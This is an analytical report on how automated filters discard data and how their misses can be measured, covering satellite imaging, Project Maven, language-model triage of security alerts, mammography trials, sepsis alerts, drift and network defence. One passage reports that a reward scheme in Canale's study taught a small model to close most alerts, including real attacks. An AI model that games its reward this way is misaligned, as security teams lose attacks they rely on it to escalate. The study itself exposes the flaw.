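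Conditions in orbit can differ from those in training. Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, trained software to find unusual objects at sea and tested it on simulated images before ESA's Φsat-2 mission flew it. Early experiments showed that real images differed significantly from the simulated ones. They concluded that engineers should distinguish testing whether the software runs properly in orbit from testing whether its findings are scientifically reliable. A filter could run properly and still reject the wrong images.

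NASA's Dynamic Targeting makes its selection even earlier, before the main instrument records anything. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite that looks ahead along its path, analyses the preliminary image on board, and uses the result to decide where to point for a better image of the ground below. It might avoid a cloud, or turn towards a storm or a source of heat. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports that CogniSAT-6 had demonstrated the method in orbit for avoiding clouds by July 2025, but that few spacecraft carry instruments agile enough to use it.

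The energy available to an Earth observation satellite determines how selective its software must be. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) describes many existing methods as "greedy", meaning they choose the most valuable target available at each moment. A greedy satellite can spend its energy on a fairly good target and have too little left for a better one a minute later. Researchers therefore compare these methods with a calculation that is given the whole path in advance, which no real satellite has.

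Designs differ in how they handle rejected data. CloudScout discards it. A ranking system keeps low-ranked tiles on board, but the satellite may overwrite them if it soon needs the storage for new pictures. With Dynamic Targeting, the satellite never takes a detailed image of the place it doesn't choose, so nobody can recover one later.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, began as software to help analysts search drone video. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how operators had been looking through footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment. The current Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military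 system*.

Image-recognition models in Maven detect and classify objects on the battlefield. Yellow boxes on the screen mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike. Another program proposes which weapon to use against each target. In a demonstration that Newsmax describes, the system turns a detected threat into a series of targeting steps and presents a commander with options. Maven therefore influences both which objects people look at and which responses they consider.

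The Pentagon has expanded the Maven Smart System quickly. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026. In September a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), though the two figures may not count users in the same way. The Pentagon's AI chief also said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Consolidation saves analysts from switching between programs, but it may leave them with fewer independent results to compare.

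Officials have mostly described Maven's speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people. If 20 people reviewed 1,000 recommendations an hour, with one person assigned to each, they would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The two figures come from different settings, so this is only a rough indication of scale, not a measured review time.

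The actual pace of strikes was much lower than that maximum. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Newsmax. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, Maven could recommend that many targets in half an hour or less. People, weapons and aircraft would still limit how many targets the military struck, and someone would have to choose among the recommendations. Neither the hourly rate nor the staffing comparison measures how many recommendations analysts reject or how many targets the software misses.

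There is little independent evidence of Maven's accuracy in combat. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it performed in the war. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced early military AI to targeting there, and found no evidence that AI reduced it. This counts against claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it does not by itself show that the software caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can also affect civilian harm.

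Newsmax reported in April 2026 that the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model let users question Maven in ordinary language, had demanded that the Pentagon not use the model for fully automated strikes. The Pentagon objected, and the arrangement was coming to an end. A rule requiring human approval does not ensure that people check the software's recommendations carefully rather than defer to them.

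For an analyst, Maven's marks mainly work as a ranking. An object that the models fail to recognise can still appear in the picture, without a box. But analysts cannot watch everything from more than 150 sources, so an unmarked vehicle may receive no attention. There is little public information on how long the military keeps unmarked footage. If the footage survives, an analyst could find the vehicle later, though perhaps too late to inform the decision.

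### Alert triage in security operations centres

In a security operations centre, detection software filters the telemetry before triage begins, raising an alert when activity matches a known attack or departs from normal behaviour. First-tier analysts then close each alert or escalate it to someone who investigates further. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed as intrusions.

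Estimates of how many alerts are false vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on software for alert triage, cites research in which false-positive rates approach 99% and industry reports of 40 to 45%. Both figures are evidently shares of all alerts. The difference matters for staffing, because 10,000 alerts would include about 100 real ones under the first estimate and at least 5,500 under the second.

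At five minutes an alert, ten analysts working eight hours each could examine only 960 of the 10,000 alerts. A team can respond by raising the detectors' thresholds, reading only the alerts with the highest severity scores, or having software close some alerts before a person reads them.

Large language models, which generate text and can operate other programs, have made the last option more attractive. A fixed rule closes an alert because of a property that someone anticipated, such as a familiar address, while a language model can investigate the alert. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, each test gives the model one alert and a searchable store of the organisation's logs. The model might look up the computer that raised the alert, find an unfamiliar login, search for other activity by the same account, and then decide whether to escalate. CORTEX divides this work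 among several language-model agents, which produced fewer false positives than a single model in its experiments.

*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing language-model methods take three to five seconds per alert, which it describes as too slow for real-time triage. That is certainly too slow for software that must stop a packet in transit, but it is less of an obstacle for a queue of alerts. At five seconds each, one model would take about 14 hours to process 10,000 alerts, and several copies could work in parallel at extra cost.

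Early accuracy tests looked promising. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 100 alerts, and the model correctly classified all 50 false alerts and 48 of the 50 real ones. On a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 recognised all 30 false alerts and four of the five real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recognised four of the five real alerts, but mistook three false ones for real.

These sets are too small to show how the models would perform in service. By the 3/*n* rule, no errors on 50 false alerts is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. If 9,900 of 10,000 daily alerts were false, analysts would receive almost 600 false alerts at that rate, several times the number of real ones. One miss among only five real alerts is very little evidence about recall. The first set also has equal numbers of real and false alerts, unlike a working queue in which 99% are false.

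*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a less favourable result, in which a model closed about 90% of the false alerts but also a third to a half of the alerts for real attacks. These losses multiplied with those of the detectors, which had raised alerts on 39 of 73 attacks, a recall of 53%. After the model closed alerts, recall fell to between 30% and 37%.

Language models also make it harder to set an alert threshold that matches how many alerts analysts can review. A conventional detector produces a score, so a team with too many alerts can raise the cut-off. A model that answers only "close" or "escalate" produces no score. The team could instead ask the model to rank the alerts, and analysts could work down the list as far as time allows. A real alert that the model ranked too low would stay in the queue, where an analyst with spare time might still reach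 it.

Closing an alert removes it from the queue but does not necessarily delete the logs behind it. Security teams generally keep logs for a set period, so an investigator who learns of an intrusion can still find the alert that the software dismissed. Until then, the attacker can continue. *Information-Dense Reasoning* recommends human review and auditable records, but these can reveal the intrusion earlier only if someone reads the closed alerts before the logs expire.

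## How much of what mattered does a triage filter discard?

An analyst who opens an escalated alert usually finds out whether it was a false alarm. Nobody opens an alert that the software closed, so a wrong closure looks the same in the records as a correct one. A security team may therefore know the software's precision, for example that 40% of its escalated alerts are real, without knowing whether it finds nine attacks in ten or one in ten.

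Retraining the software on analysts' verdicts doesn't solve this, because, as with the satellite filters, nobody labels the items it rejects.

### Auditing the rejected items

People can estimate how many real items a filter discards by examining a random sample of its rejects. If a sample of *n* rejects contains no real items, they can be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that fewer than about 3 in *n* of all the rejects are real.

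Suppose the software rejects a million items, and auditors examine a random 3,000 of them without finding a miss. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, so the million rejected items could still include 1,000 misses. If they did, a sample of 3,000 would contain three misses on average, but about 5% of samples would contain none.

The bound is even weaker when converted to recall. Suppose the software also passed on 100 real items. The clean audit is then compatible with a recall anywhere from 9% (100 out of 1,100, if it missed 1,000) to 100% (if it missed none). To show a recall of at least 90%, the level that the Defense Science Board wanted from its onboard filter, the auditors would have to rule out more than 11 misses in the million. That would require a clean sample of about 220,000 items, which would take one person nearly two working years to check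 at one minute each.

Finding misses in the audit raises the bound: the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one miss in the sample and about 6.3 with two. If auditors wrongly label 1% of harmless items as real, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 apparent misses, so a second person has to check each one. If they recognise only 80% of real items, the bound from a clean audit of 3,000 rises from 1,000 misses in the million to 1,250.

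Auditors can concentrate on items that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common. If 100,000 of the million rejects lie in that band, finding no misses in 3,000 checks would suggest that the band contains at most about 100. Those checks would give no information about the other 900,000 rejects, which include any real items that the software scored well below the threshold.

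A security team can also plant known cases, for example by staging 30 attacks on its own network and counting how many the software escalates. If it escalates all 30, the rule of three puts the miss rate for such attacks below about 10%, a claim that would otherwise need some 220,000 random checks. But the result covers only the kinds of attack the team thought to stage.

### Breast screening

Doctors can later count some of the tumours they missed, because an overlooked tumour often grows until it causes symptoms. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal result and before the next scheduled examination, or within two years if none is due.

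The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

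Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The rate ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result shows that AI support was not appreciably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

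Recall (doctors call it sensitivity) was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

AI-supported screening had higher recall, finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Some would probably have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm.

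MASAI also doesn't show what happens when software discards an examination, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The AITIC trial tested that step with an AI strategy that treated an examination as normal, without any radiologist, if software classified it as low risk. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women's mammograms also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could check what the software had discarded. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under the AI strategy, according to an abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer.

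OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two strategies together found 252 cancers, of which 24 were found only by standard reading and 54 only by the AI strategy. The AI strategy therefore found 228 and standard reading 198. The software had classified 11 of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed as low risk, so no radiologist would have seen them under that strategy. Nine of those 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AI strategy also called back about 14% more women for further tests.

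If the reduction in workload came entirely from unread examinations, the software cleared about 20,000 women, and 11 cancers among them is roughly one in 1,800. A random audit of 3,000 of those examinations would have contained between one and two cancers on average, and none about 17% of the time. Even the full second reading does not reveal every miss, because cancers overlooked under both strategies were not counted.

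More cancers also count as missed when follow-up is longer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, long enough to cover the three years between British screening rounds. The software's recall was 54%, against 44% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. These figures are lower than MASAI's partly because of the longer follow-up and partly because they describe a single reader instead of a whole screening process.

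Testing software only on cancers that screening found can overestimate an improvement. In the Norwegian study that described MASAI's reading rule, a newer version of the software gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the older version. The newer version did no better on interval cancers, which the original readers had missed. It gave its highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

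A filter can also miss items that never reach it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that an old coding error at NHS Grampian in Scotland stopped the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of those in the study, from reaching the software. The software's exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260 examinations. Radiologists still read these women's mammograms, but if the clinic had treated "no flag" as "normal", it would have cleared thousands of women whose images neither the software nor a radiologist had examined.

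### Chest X-rays and sepsis alerts

Some software goes further and reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran such a product on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and compared its output with the judgement of specialist radiologists. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (99.1%), including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The original hospital reports identified about 72% of the abnormal images.

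The software would have saved little work, however, because it correctly cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, or about 8% of the total workload. It would also have wrongly cleared ten abnormal images, so about one in 13 of its automatic "normal" reports would have been wrong, although only one of those omitted a critical finding. AITIC could clear many more examinations partly because fewer than 1% of women in breast screening have cancer, whereas more than 70% of these patients had something abnormal.

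The software in these studies performed well on the whole, but a widely used product can have low recall for years. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, offered a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%.

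The researchers could count the misses because they identified sepsis from each patient's records, whether or not the model had raised an alert. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model by then. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

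### Language models that triage security alerts

Researchers can measure how many attack alerts a language model dismisses if they already know which alerts came from an attack. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of recorded telemetry through a working alert system. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 225 came from an attack. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 investigated every alert under five procedures and dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

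The best of the five procedures closed about 1,110 alerts, of which 91 were attacks. About 92% of its closures were therefore correct, even though it missed 40% of the attack alerts. The share of correct closures would look even better in a live queue with a smaller proportion of attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites a measurement at one large operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

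Many of the errors followed a search that returned nothing. One procedure dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong account or the wrong hour. Asking the model to check its own work didn't help. In one procedure, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

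The researchers then designed a system in which one copy of the model proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides, with stricter requirements for closing an alert than for escalating it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the other procedures. But errors on the same test alerts had guided the system's design.

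Those alerts were also unusually easy to separate. Two detection rules, both for failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The same instruction would work much less well on live web servers, where many harmless requests fail. Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, about 1,800 times the share at the operations centre in the survey.

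Staff at Amazon Web Services tested their own investigation software on 794 cases they had simulated from 129 real incident patterns (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026, *SIR-Bench*). The software missed 14 of 475 attacks (97.1% recall) and escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases, dismissing the other 73.4%. The staff estimate that experienced analysts under time pressure catch 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. At the software's dismissal rate, a team with 10,000 mostly harmless alerts a day would still have about 2,700 to read.

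*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language model handled six synthetic alerts without an error, while a set of fixed rules had a recall of 0.75. With six alerts, that recall means the rules caught three of the four real ones, so the model's advantage was only one alert.

*CT0* (2026) describes a much larger test, in which about 1.59 million alerts were grouped into 47,064 sets and a language model chose about a quarter of the sets for review. The chosen sets included 6.0% of those that belonged to attacks. Choosing at random would have kept about 25%, and ranking the sets by how many alerts they held kept 42.4%. The model saw only the type of alert and a rough count, so the test shows that this information was not enough for it, not that language models cannot rank alerts.

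*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a simulated company in which a fixed policy decided which alerts the model was allowed to close. The detectors found 127 attacks in three simulated periods. The policy sent 102 of them to analysts whatever the model concluded, and the model wrongly removed none of the other 25. By the 3/*n* rule, no misses in 25 attacks is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 12%. In three new simulated periods, the model removed four attacks.

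The same study shows how training can teach a model to discard too much. The researcher, Canale, gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alarm, 0 for sending a false alarm to review, −1 for closing a real attack and 0.5 for sending a real attack to review. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, the average score is 1 − 2*p* for closing it and 0.5*p* for sending it to review, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of alerts for kinds of attack it had not seen, up from 36%. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause but could not test that directly.

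There is much less evidence from live alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at the security company Sophos that uses conventional machine learning, not a language model. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million customer alerts and closed 61% of them automatically, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. In the training data, analysts had judged about 13% of alerts worth investigating. If the same share of live alerts was worth investigating, and the false-negative rate is the share of those that the system closed, it wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts.

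These alerts came from real traffic, but the labels came from analysts. Sophos labels an alert as benign when analysts decline to investigate it, and the system learns to predict that decision. If analysts dismiss a real attack, it is recorded as harmless, and software that dismisses a similar alert is scored as correct. The 1.36% therefore measures disagreement with analysts, which can be higher or lower than the share of attacks missed.

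### Drift

Even an accurate measurement of recall goes out of date because of drift, a change after training in the data a system receives or in what those data mean. A hospital may buy new X-ray machines, a company may install software that behaves in unfamiliar ways, or attackers may adopt new tools. When Google's mammography software ran on live cases at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alerts.

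Common summary statistics can hide drift. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of files and tested it on the next eleven. Its ability to rank malware above harmless files, on a scale where 1 is perfect, never fell below 0.9986. But the threshold he had set to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families the detector had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly malware total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this unfamiliar malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. Retraining every month kept the share of malware caught between 96% and 99.5%.

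Changes in harmless data can have a much larger effect. Another detector in the study sent 0.09% of ordinary files for closer inspection, but 29.9% when Canale tested it on harmless programs that developers had built with a set of tools missing from the training data. An engineer would immediately notice a more than 300-fold rise in flagged files.

Missed attacks are much harder to notice. In the earlier example, a detector flags about 10 hostile events and 1,000 harmless ones each day. If attackers change their methods and the detector misses all 10, the daily total falls from 1,010 to 1,000, but it already varies by about 32 from day to day by chance. Someone counting alerts will therefore notice a new camera or a new kind of harmless program, but seldom a new kind of attack.

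Engineers can watch for drift by comparing the distributions of current inputs and scores with those from training, which needs no labels and gives an early warning. To learn whether recall has changed, they need labelled cases from audits or from planted attacks that they update as attackers' methods change. In Canale's simulation, a pipeline caught 88% of the attack types its rules had been tuned for and 17% of the types he had kept out of tuning. Replaying last year's attacks would measure recall only on the types the rules were tuned for.

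### From medicine to rare events and hidden opponents

Medical trials show that a triage filter can reduce work without an obvious loss of recall, at least where software and specialists look at the same standard kind of image. Their figures do not apply to network defence or military surveillance, partly because real cases are much rarer there. In MASAI, seven or eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared within two years, almost 800 cancers in all. If only 0.01% of alerts are real, a security trial would need nearly eight million alerts to include as many real cases. A team that receives 10,000 alerts a day would take more than two years to collect them, and attackers' methods would change in the meantime.

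Later outcomes are also a less reliable guide to misses in network defence than in cancer screening. National health records can show who developed cancer after a normal result, whereas attackers try to avoid detection. A criminal who encrypts a company's files and demands money reveals that the defences failed, but a spy who copies the files and leaves may never be found. A team that counts only the misses that come to light will overestimate its recall, especially against the most careful attackers. The onboard filter has the same difficulty, since a missile launcher that it failed to report may drive away.

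AITIC's method applies more readily to other settings than its results do. An air force could record everything on some flights and have analysts search all the footage, including what the filter would have held back. A security team could run its software in shadow mode, where it records its decisions without acting on them, while analysts continue to read every alert. Both would need a great deal of labour. At 10,000 alerts a day and one real alert in 10,000, a month of shadow mode would yield about 30 real alerts, just enough to show a recall above 90% if the software caught them all. At five minutes an alert, reading all 300,000 alerts would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of one analyst's work.

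## How does network defence software decide to block traffic?

A triage filter selects what a person reads, but network defence software can also block traffic from reaching a computer, often before anyone has looked at it. A false positive then cuts off someone's connection, which is worse than wasting five minutes of an analyst's time.

### Detection and prevention

An intrusion detection system reports suspicious traffic, and an intrusion prevention system also stops it. The difference depends largely on where the sensor sits. A passive sensor reads a copy of the traffic, so the original packets reach their destination whatever the sensor finds. An inline sensor sits in the path of the traffic and can drop packets. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* describes passive sensors as more common and gives blocking attacks as the main reason for placing a sensor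 inline.

A passive sensor can still trigger a response. It might make a firewall block the sender's later traffic, or send both computers a forged message that closes their connection. Either response takes effect after the first packets have arrived, which is too late to stop an attack that needs only one packet. An inline sensor can block packets before they arrive, but it delays every packet, and a fault in it can interrupt all the traffic.

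Many products can both report suspicious traffic and block it, and the US standards agency NIST covers the two functions together in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). An administrator can typically run a rule in reporting mode for some weeks before switching it to blocking. The rule makes the same mistakes in both modes, but in blocking mode its false positives stop harmless traffic, as TechTarget's *The basics of network intrusion prevention systems* warns.

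### One connection, from capture to expiry

Suppose an unfamiliar computer connects to a company's web server at 2 a.m. and requests a file whose path begins with "../../". Attackers use such paths to reach files outside the folder that a website is supposed to show. The request must pass through an inline sensor to reach the server.

The sensor first captures the packets and reads their headers, which give the sender's and recipient's addresses, the protocol, and the port (a number that identifies the service). It also reassembles the request, because an attacker can split suspicious text across two packets. Encryption often hides the request. Unless the sensor can decrypt the traffic, or sits behind a machine that does, it can use only the addresses, sizes and timing.

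Next, the sensor compares the request with a library of patterns taken from known attacks. Pattern rules are fast, and an administrator can see exactly which one matched, but they miss attacks nobody has written a pattern for. They also match text regardless of its purpose, so a programmer who posts an example of this attack on the company's forum may have the post blocked.

An anomaly model then compares the connection with normal behaviour. Suppose the server usually gets 40 requests a minute from one network at that hour, with a standard deviation of 10. A hundred requests would be six standard deviations above the average. If traffic followed a bell curve, that would happen by chance about once in a billion minutes, but large swings are much more common in real traffic. A newsletter, a ticket sale or a new backup program can cause such a jump, and a model that blocks all unusual traffic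 will block this legitimate traffic too.

The software combines the evidence into a score. One method starts with the odds that a connection is hostile and multiplies them, for each signal, by how many times as common that signal is among hostile connections as among harmless ones. In the earlier example of 10 hostile events in a million, an alarm is 990 times as common among hostile events, so it raises the probability from 0.001% to about 1%. If the unusual volume is 50 times as common among hostile connections, the probability rises to about 33%.

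That second step is valid only if the two signals are independent. A security company that the owner hired to test the server would set off both, so multiplying them would greatly overstate the danger. Many products instead add points for each signal and rank connections by the total, which is not a probability.

The software compares the score with one or more thresholds and picks a response, such as recording the connection, slowing it or dropping it. To block traffic, it drops the current packet and adds a rule to block later ones. A rule that blocks the sender's address is narrow, and the attacker can evade it by changing address. A rule that blocks every path containing "../" would still work after that change but would stop more harmless requests.

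Finally, the block expires. Internet providers reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used at 2 a.m. may belong to a customer the next day. A whole office or many households may also share an address, so blocking it can shut out other people. If the block expires too soon, though, the attacker can wait and try again.

### Rate limits and denial-of-service attacks

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send a target so much traffic that it can't serve its real users. These computers usually belong to a botnet, a collection of devices that attackers have hijacked. Each packet may look harmless, so a sensor that checks packets one at a time has little evidence of an attack.

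A rate limit caps how much one sender may send in a given period, for example 100 web requests a minute. Five colleagues who share an office IP address would reach that cap together if each opened a page with 20 images in the same minute. A botnet of 100,000 devices could send 165,000 requests a second in total while each device stayed under the cap. Rate limits therefore work best against a single source that sends heavy traffic.

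The software has to find something the hostile packets have in common to block a botnet's attack. Yoachimik's *Defending the Internet* (2025) describes how Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for websites and other networks, stopped a DDoS attack on a hosting provider in mid-May 2025. The attack peaked at 7.3 terabits a second, then the largest on record, and delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds. It came from more than 122,000 addresses in 161 countries. Almost all of it was UDP packets, which a computer can send without first setting up a connection.

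Cloudflare announces the same internet address from all its data centres, so each hijacked device's packets went to the nearest one. That spread the attack over 477 data centres, or about 15 gigabits a second each at the peak if the load had been even. (It was not, since nearly half the traffic came from Brazil and Vietnam.) The servers then worked through a sequence without any person involved:

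1. Each server copied a sample of its packets to an analysis program. The traffic itself did not wait for the analysis.
2. The program looked for shared values in the packet headers and built several candidate "fingerprints", each a different combination of those values.
3. It counted how many sampled packets matched each candidate and picked the one with the most matches.
4. Once the count passed a threshold, meant to prevent false positives, the server installed a rule that dropped every matching packet.
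5. Servers shared their best fingerprints with one another, within each data centre and worldwide.
6. When the attack ended, the rule timed out.

Detection here works on a copy of some of the traffic, while enforcement acts on the live traffic. Sampling works well for detecting a flood, because a pattern that fills the line will certainly appear in the sample, but it would be a poor way to find a single request containing "../../".

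The choice of fingerprint determines which legitimate traffic the system also blocks. Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* explains that when an attack comes from many addresses, the system leaves the sender's address out of the fingerprint because it is a weak indicator. The system cannot choose a fingerprint by match count alone, because the broadest one always matches the most packets. A fingerprint of "all UDP" would have caught 99.996% of the May attack, along with any video call to the same address. Yoachimik lists accuracy as an aim but does not explain how the system limits how broad its fingerprints are.

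He warns that aggressive limits on UDP can disrupt internet telephony, video conferences, online games and VPNs, the encrypted tunnels that staff use to work remotely. Blocking one UDP port too broadly can stop computers from synchronising their clocks. Some blocks do no harm because the port belongs to an obsolete service, such as one that replies with a quotation of the day.

Yoachimik did not report how quickly the first server began dropping packets. Cloudflare's documentation says it takes up to three seconds on average to detect and mitigate such attacks. At this attack's average rate, three seconds would have let in about 2.5 terabytes, or 5 gigabytes per data centre. A company with its own 10-gigabit connection could not have used the same method alone, however fast its software, because the flood would have filled the connection before it reached the filter.

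This account comes from the company that sells the protection. Yoachimik wrote that the system needed no human intervention, triggered no alerts and caused no incidents, but he did not say how many legitimate packets it dropped. An absence of incidents is weaker evidence than such a count, because users seldom report a call that breaks up for 45 seconds.

Larger attacks followed. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) describes one in late 2025 that lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare stopped that one automatically too. In its report on the first half of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) cites such attacks to argue that there is "no practical window for human intervention".

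Cloudflare's claim is right for an attack of 35 seconds, but most attacks last longer. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports that only 3.1% of the attacks that the security company Netscout observed in the same half-year lasted a minute or less. The number of attacks is a better argument for automation. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million attacks on its network layer, about 8,200 an hour, and 96% of them ended within ten minutes. No team of analysts could study that many, even if every attack lasted long enough. But the longest attack by one major botnet family ran for almost 50 hours, which left people ample time to correct the software's rule.

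### Bot scores

Websites also face automated programs that send modest amounts of traffic, for instance to try stolen passwords or buy up concert tickets. Bot-scoring software estimates how likely it is that a request came from a program rather than a person. It uses signs such as whether the browser behaves as its stated version should, how evenly spaced the requests are, and what the same address did earlier.

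A site can respond to a middling score with a challenge, a test that the visitor or their browser must pass. Cloudflare's documentation lists challenges between blocking and logging, and gives each rule a default response based on the level of confidence that matching traffic belongs to an attack. A challenge takes most people a few seconds, but it can shut out someone with an unusual browser or a disability that makes the test hard. It also stops harmless programs that cannot take the test, such as price-comparison tools or a business partner's ordering system.

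Cloudflare tests new DDoS rules before it decides their default response. Its *Network-layer DDoS Attack Protection* warns that a customer who forces a rule to block during testing may drop legitimate traffic. Customers can set a rule to only log traffic, and lower its sensitivity until it no longer matches their ordinary visitors.

### Isolating computers and suspending accounts

Blocking traffic at the edge of a network is not enough to stop an attacker who is already inside. Microsoft's Defender security products include a function called automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from computers, email, accounts and applications into a single incident. It identifies the computers and accounts the attacker is using and restricts them.

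"Containing" a computer blocks communication between it and other devices. "Isolating" it, a newer function still in preview, cuts most of its traffic but keeps its link to the security services so that staff can investigate. Isolation has a time limit, and staff can end it sooner. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, automatic isolation applies only to employees' workstations. For critical machines such as domain controllers, the servers that check logins for a whole organisation, the software blocks particular ports and directions of traffic instead.

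Suspending an account can do more damage than isolating a computer, because one account may give access to many systems. If the software suspends an employee's account, the employee loses email, files and payroll together. If the account belongs to a program, such as the one that makes nightly backups, the program stops, and perhaps nobody notices until someone needs a backup. Defender has a milder option that leaves the account working but blocks suspicious uses of it on protected computers.

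Microsoft states that its containment actions maintain a confidence of 99% or higher. By confidence it means precision, so at 99% one action in 100 is a mistake. Microsoft bases the figure on live data, which is better than a laboratory test, but it also classifies the cases itself, partly with machine learning. If the software that classifies the cases makes the same mistakes as the software that acted on them, the figure will be too high.

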